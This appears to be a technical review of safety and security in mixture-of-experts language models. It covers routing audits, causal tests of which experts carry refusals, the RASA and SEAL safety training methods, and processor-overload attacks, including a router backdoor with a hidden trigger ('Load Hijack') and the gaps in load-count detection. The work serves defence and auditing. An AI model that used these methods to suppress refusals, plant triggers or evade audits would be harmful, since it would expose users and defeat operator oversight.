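Averaging routing over a whole prompt hides short triggers, but an operator can still look for them by scoring each token as the model runs and storing only the highest score. The operator then cannot check old prompts for signs of a backdoor that are discovered later.

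The counts for a one-token prompt are the same as its full trace, and the counts for a prompt of a few tokens may still reveal most of the text. The operator can discard these counts or pool them with those of other prompts. Pooled totals can also leak a prompt's counts if somebody obtains two totals that differ only by that prompt and subtracts one from the other. The operator can reduce this risk by publishing totals for fixed periods and not recalculating them on request.

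Sharing records with an outside auditor raises the same problem. If the auditor may not read users' prompts, they should not receive full traces either. They can instead give the operator a detector to run and receive only its scores. But the auditor then cannot read the text behind an alarm or look for patterns the detector was not built to find, and must trust the operator to run the detector correctly.

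Checkpoint audits avoid most of these difficulties because the auditor chooses the prompts. The auditor can keep full traces of public or synthetic text without exposing any user. However, traces from a model fine-tuned on private data could help someone test whether a particular text was in that data.

### Limiting access to the hardware

An operator who protects stored records also has to control who can observe the machine. Ding and colleagues suggest restricting access to performance counters, precise timers and certain memory functions, and looking for programs that probe memory unusually often. These restrictions also make auditing harder, since *ROUTESCAN* depends on the same kind of GPU data. The operator could let one trusted audit process read the counters and block everyone else, but then outsiders could no longer check the figures independently.

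Fu and colleagues' result is also a reason to limit co-location by not running sensitive prompts on hardware shared with other customers' programs. This may leave some hardware idle, but the operator can still record routing in full for an audit.

Separate hardware does not protect users from whoever controls the machine. Jo and colleagues attacked a model inside a confidential virtual machine, which is meant to keep data secret even from the computer's owner. Their attacker controlled the host system, and the attack slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%. A company that rents machines for a private model therefore has to treat the provider as a possible observer.

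If the company does not trust the provider, it can hide the routing itself. *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (Yang and Liu, 2026) describes a system for an MoE model that reads DNA sequences and has eight experts per layer. A trusted computer runs the router and sends disguised inputs to untrusted machines that hold the experts. To hide which experts the router selected, the system can send work to all eight and ignore the unwanted results. Each token took 220 to 376 milliseconds to generate, depending on how much of the routing the system hid. Running every expert would add far more computation in a model that uses four of 128 experts.

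Encryption is another option. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a method in which servers compute on encrypted inputs, with extra work at each layer to disguise the routing. It reports that this reduced the routing leak to near chance. *SecMoE* (2026) uses cryptography to hide from the server which experts are selected, while trying to avoid the computation needed to run all of them.

These methods restrict auditors too. In Yang and Liu's system, the trusted computer can still keep a full trace, but an auditor who measures activity on the untrusted machines learns little about the routing. *SecMoE* hides the choice of experts from the server's operator, who therefore could not audit the routing of users' prompts.

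## Judging how far safe behaviour depends on the chosen experts

Anyone who controls the serving software can change a router's selections as well as record them. How much harm this could do depends on whether the model's refusals and other safe behaviour rely on particular experts. If a handful of experts produce most refusals, a small change in routing could stop the model from refusing, but if the whole network contributes, an attacker might have to change the routing so much that the model no longer gives useful answers.

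To show that safe behaviour depends on the chosen experts, a researcher has to change the selection and see whether the answer changes, because routing traces show only correlation. An expert may be used more during refusals because it handles apologies, and the model might refuse just as often without it. Zhang and colleagues found that routing hardly differs between a refusal and a compliant answer, but an expert that the router uses equally in both could still be essential to refusing.

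### What a causal test needs

Deactivating almost any group of experts disturbs a model. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for the experts that a model needs to answer particular factual questions, and found that deactivating the same number of randomly chosen experts also had a noticeable effect. A safety experiment therefore needs a random control. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts, and deactivating five suspected safety experts reduces this to 50. If deactivating five random experts reduces it to 70, only 20 of the 30 lost refusals suggest that the suspected experts play a special role.

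The random experts should come from the same layers as the suspected ones and receive about as many tokens. The researcher should draw several random sets, since one set may be unusual. The knowledge study also included a stricter control, which silenced the experts picked for a different question. Silencing these had an effect only 2–3% above that of silencing random experts, so the method was rarely just picking experts that every question needs. A safety study could, for example, silence experts picked for politeness.

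The altered model must also still work. A damaged model may refuse less because it writes nonsense, or look safer because it refuses everything. The researcher should count incoherent answers separately from refusals, and also give the altered model harmless requests and ordinary ability tests. Running the unaltered model more than once shows how much the number of refusals varies without any alteration.

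### Steering a model by its router scores

In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) present SteerMoE, a method that changes a model's behaviour through its routing without altering any weights. To find experts linked to safety, they gave each model harmful prompts with two prewritten answers, a stock refusal and a harmful reply, and calculated every expert's risk difference on the answer tokens. While the model was running, they raised the router scores of experts linked to refusals and lowered those of experts linked to harmful replies. The adjustment is just large enough to change the ranking, so a promoted expert joins the selected group without taking all the routing weight.

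They used the same approach to improve faithfulness, which here means answering from a supplied document instead of from memory. For this, they compared routing on questions with and without the document.

Across six models and 11 benchmarks, steering raised safety by up to 20 percentage points and faithfulness by up to 27%. The largest safety gain came on a jailbreak test, where the share of safe answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 7% to 27%. Mixtral gained between 3 and 14 points on four safety tests. Steering did not always improve faithfulness, and OLMoE's score on one test fell from 97% to 94%.

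The steered models still gave fluent answers, complied with all 100 harmless instructions in one test, and scored almost the same as before on ordinary reading questions. The main results include no comparison with steering random experts. However, steering also works in the opposite direction, which would be surprising if it only disrupted the models in a general way.

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that training has concentrated safe behaviour in a small group of experts. Their experiment shows that changing which experts are selected can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence about what those experts do. They identified the experts from stock refusals, so steering may work partly by making the wording of a refusal more likely.

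### Suppressing five experts in Mixtral

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, May 2026), a university course project, reached a different conclusion. It compared routing on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts across Mixtral's 256 combinations of layer and expert. When these were ranked by how often the router selected each expert, 216 showed no clear preference for either kind of prompt. When they were ranked by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly the router's scores for each expert affected the model's prediction error, 245 showed none.

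Siddiky then suppressed the five experts with the strongest preference for harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful prompts. Restricted responses (refusals and other answers that gave no real help) fell from 24 to 14 when the experts were ranked by selection, and from 34 to 22 when they were ranked by gradients. Siddiky calls safety-relevant routing "distributed" because most experts served both kinds of prompt and refusals never disappeared completely.

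The two starting values, 24 and 34, come from separate runs of the unaltered model and differ by as much as the effect in the first experiment. Changes in individual responses are more informative. In the first experiment, 18 responses went from restricted to unrestricted and eight went the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. In the second, the numbers were 15 and three, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Suppression therefore probably weakened refusals in the second experiment. But neither experiment suppressed randomly chosen experts for comparison, so suppressing any other five might have had a similar effect.

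The conclusion is also open to question, because the five suppressed experts are only 2% of the 256. If suppressing random sets of experts turned out to have no effect, the loss of 35% to 42% of refusals would suggest that safety is fairly concentrated.

### How much of a refusal passes through the experts

Earlier research on dense models found a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing this direction as the model runs makes it refuse less. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested this in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, first with a direction calculated from a whole layer and then with one calculated from a single expert's output. They compared how many of 100 harmful prompts the model answered with each direction removed.

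A single expert reproduced 78% of the whole-layer result on average when the researchers could search across layers for the best one. When they had to use the layer and token position that had worked best for the whole-layer method, one expert reproduced 54%, and all the selected experts together reproduced 61%. Marbut and colleagues attribute the gap to refusal signals that bypass the experts through attention or the residual connection.

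These percentages include harmful prompts that the models answer even without interference, up to 64% of prompts for OLMoE. Subtracting those answers shows the effect of the interference more clearly. The figures below are averages over three settings: no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a longer set of safety guidelines.

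| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Effect reproduced by one expert, free choice of layer | Effect reproduced by one expert, fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 68% | none |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 74% | 45% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 78% | 93% |

The experiment shows where a refusal signal can be found, but not whether refusals depend on it. The researchers calculated the directions by making every expert process every token, including tokens the router would have sent elsewhere. All experts in a layer also receive hidden states that already carry information about harm, so an expert that merely passes this information on could yield a useful direction even if the model would refuse just as often without that expert.

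Marbut and colleagues also tested whether routing identifies the right experts. They compared experts that the router used much more, or much less, on harmful prompts with experts picked at random from the rest. The experts picked by routing gave reliably better directions only in gpt-oss-20b. With no system prompt, those directions led the model to answer 32% of harmful prompts on average, against 12% for directions from random experts. In OLMoE, the two groups were about equal. In Mixtral, the experts picked by routing did worse in two of the three settings. An auditor should therefore not assume that the experts used more on harmful prompts are the ones refusals depend on.

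Safety instructions in the system prompt also changed the result, reducing the share of the effect that experts reproduced at the fixed layer from 76% to less than half. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention applies instructions from the system prompt, but they did not test attention separately.

### Few large experts or many small ones

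Expert size might explain why researchers disagree. Mixtral has eight large experts per layer, and each must handle many kinds of token, so no single expert may contribute much to a refusal. In a model with 64 or 128 small experts, each expert can specialise more. The last column of the table fits this explanation, and Marbut and colleagues also found more diverse routing in Mixtral than in the other two models. If expert size is the reason, Siddiky's conclusion could be right for Mixtral but wrong for models with many small experts.

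However, three models are too few to establish this, because they also differ in depth, training and how readily they refuse. When the researchers could choose the layer, the differences between the models were small. Mixtral's result ranged from 19% to 93% depending on the system prompt, a much wider spread than between the models' averages. SteerMoE also worked on Mixtral. A better test would be to train models that differ only in the size and number of their experts, give them the same safety training and silence matched groups of experts in each.

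The researchers also mean different things by concentration. Siddiky looked mainly at which experts the router uses, Marbut and colleagues at which outputs contain a refusal signal, and Fayyaz and colleagues at which experts can change the answer when promoted or demoted. A model could have widespread refusal signals and still be vulnerable to a change in a few experts.

### RASA: retraining the experts that jailbreaks reach

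The strongest evidence that safe behaviour can depend on routing comes from *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, which describes the training method RASA. RASA's developers gave OLMoE ordinary safety training, in which all the weights could change. The trained model gave safe answers to 99% or 100% of jailbreaks in each of three categories. When they made it use the original model's expert selections while reading each prompt, but its own selections while answering, the share of safe answers fell to between 54% and 61%.

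The developers call this an alignment shortcut. The training had partly taught the model to send dangerous prompts to experts that already produced refusals, while other experts could still produce compliant answers. The effect also appeared in Mixtral, where the share of safe answers fell by about 40 percentage points. The concentration of safe behaviour in particular experts may therefore depend on training as well as architecture.

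RASA is meant to prevent the shortcut by training the experts and the router in turn. It uses pairs of prompts, each with a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. The first stage freezes the router, finds the experts that are more active on the jailbreak versions and trains only those to refuse. These experts make up 10% to 15% of each layer's experts. The second stage freezes the experts and trains the router to route the jailbreak version like the plain request. The developers repeat both stages for three rounds.

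After training on all three kinds of jailbreak, OLMoE answered safely at least 98% of the time, up from between 10% and 47%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so 100% of the time, up from below 10%. Mixtral reached at least 97%. In the same tests, SteerMoE raised the share of safe answers from OLMoE and Qwen3 by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and Kim and colleagues' SafeMoE raised it by 4 to 8 points.

RASA works much less well against kinds of jailbreak that were not used in training. When Qwen3 was trained on only one of the three kinds, it answered the other two safely between 0% and 50% of the time. Even with an extended version of RASA, OLMoE gave safe answers only 45% to 55% of the time in adaptive conversations, where the attacker plans over several turns.

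The main drawback is over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that sound sensitive. It rose from 5% to 24% in Qwen3 and from 17% to 24% in OLMoE, while general ability stayed about the same. Ordinary safety training made Qwen3 reject at least 50% of such requests. The training takes little compute. For Qwen3, finding the experts took about an hour and a half on one processor, and each round of training took about nine minutes on four.

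When the developers made RASA's version of OLMoE use the original expert selections, its share of safe answers fell only from 100% to between 94% and 96%. But RASA had changed routing much less than ordinary training had, so restoring the original selections disturbed its routing less. A fairer comparison would disturb the routing of both models by the same amount.

The developers also reset the retrained experts to their original weights, and the share of safe answers fell from 100% to 31%. Resetting an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. This control is weaker than it looks, because RASA trains only the experts it selects, so many of the random ones had probably never changed. The result shows that the repair is in the experts RASA trained, but not whether training other experts would also have worked.

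The location of the selected experts depends on how they are selected. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the experts that RASA trained were in the first four of 16 layers. When RASA's developers averaged the same measure over all batches of prompts before selecting experts, the selected experts were spread almost evenly across the layers. Fayyaz and colleagues found most of their safety experts in the middle layers.

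RASA's developers tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence and had full access to the model. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on one small model.

### SEAL: training the expert that always runs

An attacker may not need access to the model to manipulate its router. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) warn in *SEAL* that adversarial prompts may shift routing away from the experts that matter most for safety. They propose putting safety training in the shared experts, which the router cannot bypass.

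SEAL adds small trainable matrices to the shared experts and leaves the router and all other experts unchanged. It trains these matrices on about 41,000 pairs of answers, teaching the model to prefer the safe answer in each pair. The matrices make up at most 0.25% of the model's parameters and can be merged into its weights, so they don't slow it down. A variant, SEAL++, also discourages changes to neurons in the shared experts that already respond differently to harmful prompts.

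The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that four models answered before and after SEAL. In the third test, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful examples. In the last test, they switched off safety-linked neurons in the routed experts, which are the experts the router chooses between.

| Model | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Plain prompts, routed neurons off |
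|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 39.4 → 14.8 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 74.2 → 13.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 48.0 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 5.9 → 13.2 |

SEAL helped most with plain harmful prompts. The protected models still answered between 24% and 58% of jailbreaks, and fine-tuning undid much of the protection. General ability fell only slightly, by at most 0.7 points for SEAL and 1.4 for SEAL++ on an average of five tests. Those tests do not measure over-refusal, which was the main drawback found with RASA.

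The last column shows that a shared expert can make up for damage elsewhere, but not in every model. Once its routed neurons were switched off, Qwen3.5 answered more harmful prompts with SEAL than without it. Its shared expert is less than a tenth as wide as that of Qwen1.5-MoE, and Meng and colleagues suggest that most of Qwen3.5's safety signal lies in the routed experts. They also suspect that training the shared expert disturbed the routing. In the harder test, which combined jailbreaks with switched-off routed neurons, SEAL also slightly raised the share of prompts that GLM answered, from 58.2% to 62.1%.

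These failures show the limits of a safeguard meant to work independently of the router. A shared expert always runs, but the hidden state it receives already contains the output of routed experts in earlier layers, and its own output is added to that of the routed experts in the same layer. A change in routing can therefore alter the shared expert's input and outweigh its output.

On Qwen1.5-MoE, training the shared expert with SEAL++ cut the share of plain harmful prompts answered from 27.5% to 13.1%. Training a similar number of parameters in selected routed experts cut it only to 22.2%, while training both cut it to 8.2%. With both trained and neurons switched off in both, the rate was 4.8%. The abstract of *SEAL* describes this figure as the result of combining SEAL with "router-level defenses", but Meng and colleagues list combining SEAL with defences of the router itself as future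 work.

Meng and colleagues tested SEAL against an attacker with partial knowledge of it, who knows that the shared experts are better protected and switches off neurons only in the routed ones (the table's last column). They did not test an attacker who studies how SEAL changed the shared experts and adapts to those changes.

A company that installs Mistral Large 4 could in principle use either method, since that model has a shared expert. But RASA was tested on models with up to 47 billion parameters and SEAL on models with up to 35 billion, while Mistral Large 4 has more than a trillion. The company would need to repeat the tests on its own copy, including the cases where SEAL backfired. It could also measure how much its model's safety depends on routing by masking groups of experts and counting refusals, with random groups of experts that are used about as often as a control.

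## Detecting overload aimed at a few experts

An attacker can also slow a model down without changing its answers. Every MoE layer waits for its busiest processor, so sending most tokens to experts on one processor delays every request in the batch.

### Why one busy processor delays everyone

Suppose an operator spreads a layer's experts over four processors, and a batch produces 4,000 assignments of tokens to experts. Each processor handles 100 assignments per millisecond.

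| | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 | Processor 4 | Time for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even load | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 ms |
| Uneven load | 2,800 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 28 ms |

The total work is the same in both cases, but in the second, three processors finish after 4 ms and wait 24 ms for the first processor. The load ratio is the busiest processor's load divided by the average load. It is 1.0 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. With four processors, it cannot exceed 4.

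The delay that users notice is smaller, because the model also spends time on attention and on moving data between processors. If those steps took another 30 ms per layer, the total would rise from 40 to 58 ms, or by 45%. (With a capacity limit, the full experts would drop some of the excess tokens, which could change answers instead of delaying them.)

### Overload from repetitive text

*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary user with no access to the model's weights can overload a processor by sending highly repetitive text. Routers spread the load across experts when text is normal because its tokens have different representations. Repeated tokens have nearly identical representations, so the router sends almost all of them to the same few experts.

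The researchers tested 13 models with the serving software vLLM, in batches of 16,384 tokens. They replaced half or all of the ordinary requests with repetitive ones and measured the first-token time, which is how long a user waits for an answer to begin. These are the results for five of the models on eight processors, as multiples of the normal time:

| Model | Expert computation, half the requests | Expert computation, all requests | First-token time, half the requests | First-token time, all requests |
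|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.01 | 2.68 | 1.61 | 2.48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.49 | 2.11 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.48 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.42 | 1.89 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.22 |

Across all 13 models, time to first token rose by 20% to 148% when every request was repetitive and by 7% to 65% when half were. The second range better reflects the delay for a user in the same batch as the attack, because a batch of only attack requests contains no other users, though it still delays those in the queue. The delay also grew with the number of processors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, attack-only batches took 22% longer on eight processors and 115% longer on 32.

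Huang and colleagues say the attack is limited because the attacker cannot choose which experts receive the repeated tokens and does not know which processors hold those experts. If Mixtral runs on two processors, for example, the two experts selected in a layer may be on different processors, which keeps the load even.

They also sent repetitive prompts to eight commercial services. The first token took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to arrive as it did for normal prompts (the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals). For gpt-oss-20b, the ratio was at least 2.4, compared with 1.2 on the researchers' own eight processors. They could not see how the services placed experts and did not include a dense model for comparison, so something other than routing may have delayed these unusual prompts.

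### Rebalancing every ten minutes

Ordinary traffic also overloads some experts, so many operators rebalance periodically. Their software counts the tokens each expert receives, copies the busiest experts to more processors and rearranges the others to even out the load. Copying is necessary when a few experts dominate. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a layer in which two experts receive about 20% of the load, so any processor that holds one of them is overloaded however the experts are arranged.

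The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives ten minutes as an example of the interval between adjustments. Experts stay on the same processors until the next adjustment, so a five-minute attack could be over before the software responds. If the model generates a token every 50 ms, ten minutes is 12,000 steps, and ordinary loads change much faster than that. *TopoEP* (2026) reports that 16% of a layer's eight busiest experts changed from one small batch to the next on mathematics data, and 20% on computer code. Rebalancing more often adds overhead, because moving an expert means copying its weights between processors.

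Huang and colleagues tested whether rebalancing stops their attack. They first placed the experts according to ordinary traffic, then according to a mixture of ordinary and attack traffic. They also tried a fixed placement that separates the experts most likely to attract repeated tokens. Their scores, converted to load ratios, are:

| Model and number of processors | Placed for ordinary traffic | Rebalanced for mixed traffic | Placed to resist the attack |
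|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 32 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Rebalancing helped only a little. The attacker didn't know which processor held each expert, and this limited the overload considerably. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight processors, the first load ratio would have been 8 if one processor had held all eight selected experts. It was only 2.4, close to the 2.5 expected if the eight experts were scattered at random.

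Llama 4 Scout selects one expert per token, so one processor received all the work under all three placements. This suggests that the test moved experts without copying them, since a second copy would have let two processors share the work. Rebalancing with copies might do better than these three placements did.

Newer systems respond to overload within a single layer or step. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) sends excess tokens, along with the expert weights needed to process them, to less busy processors. In tests with artificial loads that sent up to 95% of tokens to one expert, the MoE layer ran up to five times as fast as with standard expert parallelism. *ISER-MoE* (2026) copies busy experts while the layer is running, which removed 98% to 99% of the excess load in a replay of recorded traffic.

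*A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (Li, Wang and So, 2026) describes an engine that leaves the experts in place and calculates at every step how to divide tokens between existing copies. This cannot help if the overloaded expert has no copy. None of these three systems appears to have a published test against a deliberate attack, but the artificial loads used by Nguyen and colleagues are close to such a test.

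### A trigger hidden in the router

The supplier of a model can overcome both limits on RepetitionCurse. In August 2026, researchers described Load Hijack, an attack in which a supplier tampers with only the router's weights. When a private trigger appears in a prompt, the router sends most tokens to chosen experts that are expected to share a processor.

The attack worked in versions of Mixtral, Qwen and OLMoE on four collections of text. With the trigger, 92.3% to 95.6% of assignments went to the target experts. Without it, the target experts' share stayed within 1.1 percentage points of their share in the original model.

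The developers then ran the tampered Mixtral on four processors, with both target experts on one of them:

| Measure | Ordinary traffic | Triggered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assignments to the target experts | 23.4% | 94.5% |
| Expert computation on the target processor, relative to another processor | 0.91 | 49 (estimated) |
| Utilisation of the target processor | 45.7% | 50.4% |
| Utilisation of one of the other processors | 45.2% | 31.4% |
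| First-token time exceeded by the slowest 1% of requests | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Tokens processed per second | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The last two rows are relative to ordinary traffic.

The tampering has measurable effects even without the trigger. Mixtral's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.10 to 12.20 on ordinary web pages, although its accuracy on two standard tests fell by only 0.4 percentage points. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could notice the change in perplexity or find the altered router by comparing weights. Perplexity alone would be less reliable for OLMoE, where it rose only from 18.92 to 19.42.

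The supplier also has to predict where the operator will put the experts. The test used the simplest arrangement, which assigned experts to processors in numerical order. If the operator had put Mixtral's two target experts on different processors, and each expert received half of the redirected assignments, the load ratio would have been about 1.9 instead of 3.8.

### Why a ratio of 49 caused a much smaller delay

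The ratio of 49 compares the target processor, which handled 94.5% of the assignments, with one that handled about 1.9%. But a layer's speed depends on how much work its busiest processor has. An even share would have been 25%, so the target processor had 3.8 times the average load.

Expert computation is also only part of the total time. If it normally took about a sixth of the first-token time, making it 3.6 times as long would produce the measured 43% increase. The fall in throughput would correspond to a smaller share, about 6%. These calculations are rough because the developers do not report how long each step took.

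The time a processor takes does not always rise in proportion to the number of tokens it handles. While a model generates an answer, an expert often has few tokens to process, and the processor spends most of its time reading the expert's weights from memory, which takes as long for one token as for several. The target processor's utilisation rose by only about five percentage points, so expert computation was probably not limiting its speed most of the time.

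Delay therefore depends on the service as well as the skew. Repetitive text made four versions of Mixtral take 64% to 81% longer to produce a first token on four processors, even though the load ratio for the standard version was only about 2.2. Those batches were long prompts, which keep processors busy with calculation, and the hardware also differed.

### Counting assignments on each processor

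The Load Hijack paper also tests a way to detect the attack. A runtime audit counts the assignments each processor receives over a block of 24 prompts and raises an alarm if the load ratio exceeds 1.3. With four processors, this means that one received more than 32.5% of the assignments. An auditor can run it without knowing the trigger, the target experts or which processor is under attack.

Ordinary prompts had an average load ratio of 1.04 and caused no alarm. When every prompt contained the trigger, the ratio was 3.78. In mixed traffic, the audit missed the attack when 10% of prompts contained the trigger (a ratio of 1.21) and detected it at 20% and 30%. Interpolating between these results suggests that the audit detects the attack once about 13% of prompts contain the trigger. The developers report only average ratios for each kind of traffic, so it is unknown what share of individual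 blocks the audit would catch or wrongly flag.

The threshold of 1.3 suits Mixtral, whose few large experts share ordinary text fairly evenly, but it would cause constant false alarms on many other models. *PROBE* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ratio for ordinary traffic on two models with 128 experts per layer, and figures from other studies can be converted to this ratio.

| Study | Model | Processors | Load ratio on ordinary traffic |
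|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, reading prompts | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B | 8 | Frequent spikes above 2.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, writing answers | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B | 8 | 1.43 to 2.28 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, most uneven layer | gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Li and colleagues, writing answers | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | About 2.4 |
| Li and colleagues, writing answers | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64 | About 4.2 |

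An operator therefore has to set the threshold using ordinary traffic on the same model and number of processors, with separate thresholds for processing prompts and generating answers. Even then, the threshold would miss some attacks. Repetitive text produced a load ratio of about 2.4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight processors, which is within the range of ordinary traffic in similar models.

Token counts for individual experts are more informative. If every token in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer goes to the same eight of 128 experts, each of the eight receives 16 times the average load. *TopoEP* found that on ordinary mathematics and code, the busiest expert received about seven times the average, and at most 13 times in any layer. Counting separately for each prompt would also show which user sent the repetitive text, even if it was a small part of the batch.

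The operator also needs separate counts for each layer. Suppose that in the four-processor example, a different processor is overloaded in each of four layers. Every processor then has the same total, 4,000 assignments, and the overall load ratio is 1.0, although every layer takes 28 ms instead of 10 ms. Repetitive text could easily produce this pattern, because the attacker does not control which processors hold the busy experts.

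Operators who rebalance expert loads already collect much of this data. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a service that gathers these loads from its processors because an imbalance slows all 288 of them. If the software also redistributes tokens at every step, the monitor should use the counts from before redistribution, because successful balancing would hide the attack in the later counts.

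The operator can also check prompts for attacks that use repetitive text. Huang and colleagues found an average perplexity of 1.1 to 2.0 for their attack prompts, 3.8 to 11.8 for computer code and 9.4 or more for natural text. They consider a perplexity filter impractical because it could reject legitimate code and would need a second model to check every request. However, the average perplexities of attack prompts and legitimate text don't overlap, and a standard file-compression program could probably identify extreme repetition with little computation. Neither check would catch Load Hijack, whose trigger can appear in otherwise normal text.

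### After an alarm

A sudden run of mathematics questions can also overload a few experts, so an alarm does not prove that anyone has attacked the service. The operator can run the flagged prompts through a trusted copy of the model. If the copy routes them the same way, the prompts caused the overload, not tampering with the weights.

If the model is suspect, Load Hijack proposes taking it out of service and retraining only its router on ordinary text, with a penalty for uneven loads. This can be done without knowing the trigger. In Mixtral, it reduced the target experts' share of assignments when the trigger was present from 94.5% to 24.3%, close to the original model's 24.5%. Retraining took 2.8 hours, compared with 8.5 hours for the tampering.

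The repair also left perplexity on ordinary text well above the original 9.10, reducing it only from 12.20 to 11.15. Nguyen and colleagues warn that forcing a trained model to route evenly may disrupt what its experts have learned. An operator who has a trusted copy of the original router can avoid both problems by restoring it.

### Why planted answers can leave the counts unchanged

An attack that slows a service by overloading a processor has to send that processor more assignments, which the monitor counts. The attacker can therefore reduce the signal only by reducing the overload. If the load ratio in every layer stays below 1.3, expert computation takes at most about 30% longer than with a perfectly even load, and the whole request usually slows by a smaller percentage. This lets an operator choose a threshold based on how much delay is acceptable.

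A backdoor that changes answers, such as BadMoE, can work through what an expert computes without sending that expert enough extra tokens to overload a processor. Normal load counts are good evidence that nobody is overloading particular experts, but they provide almost no information about whether the answers are safe.
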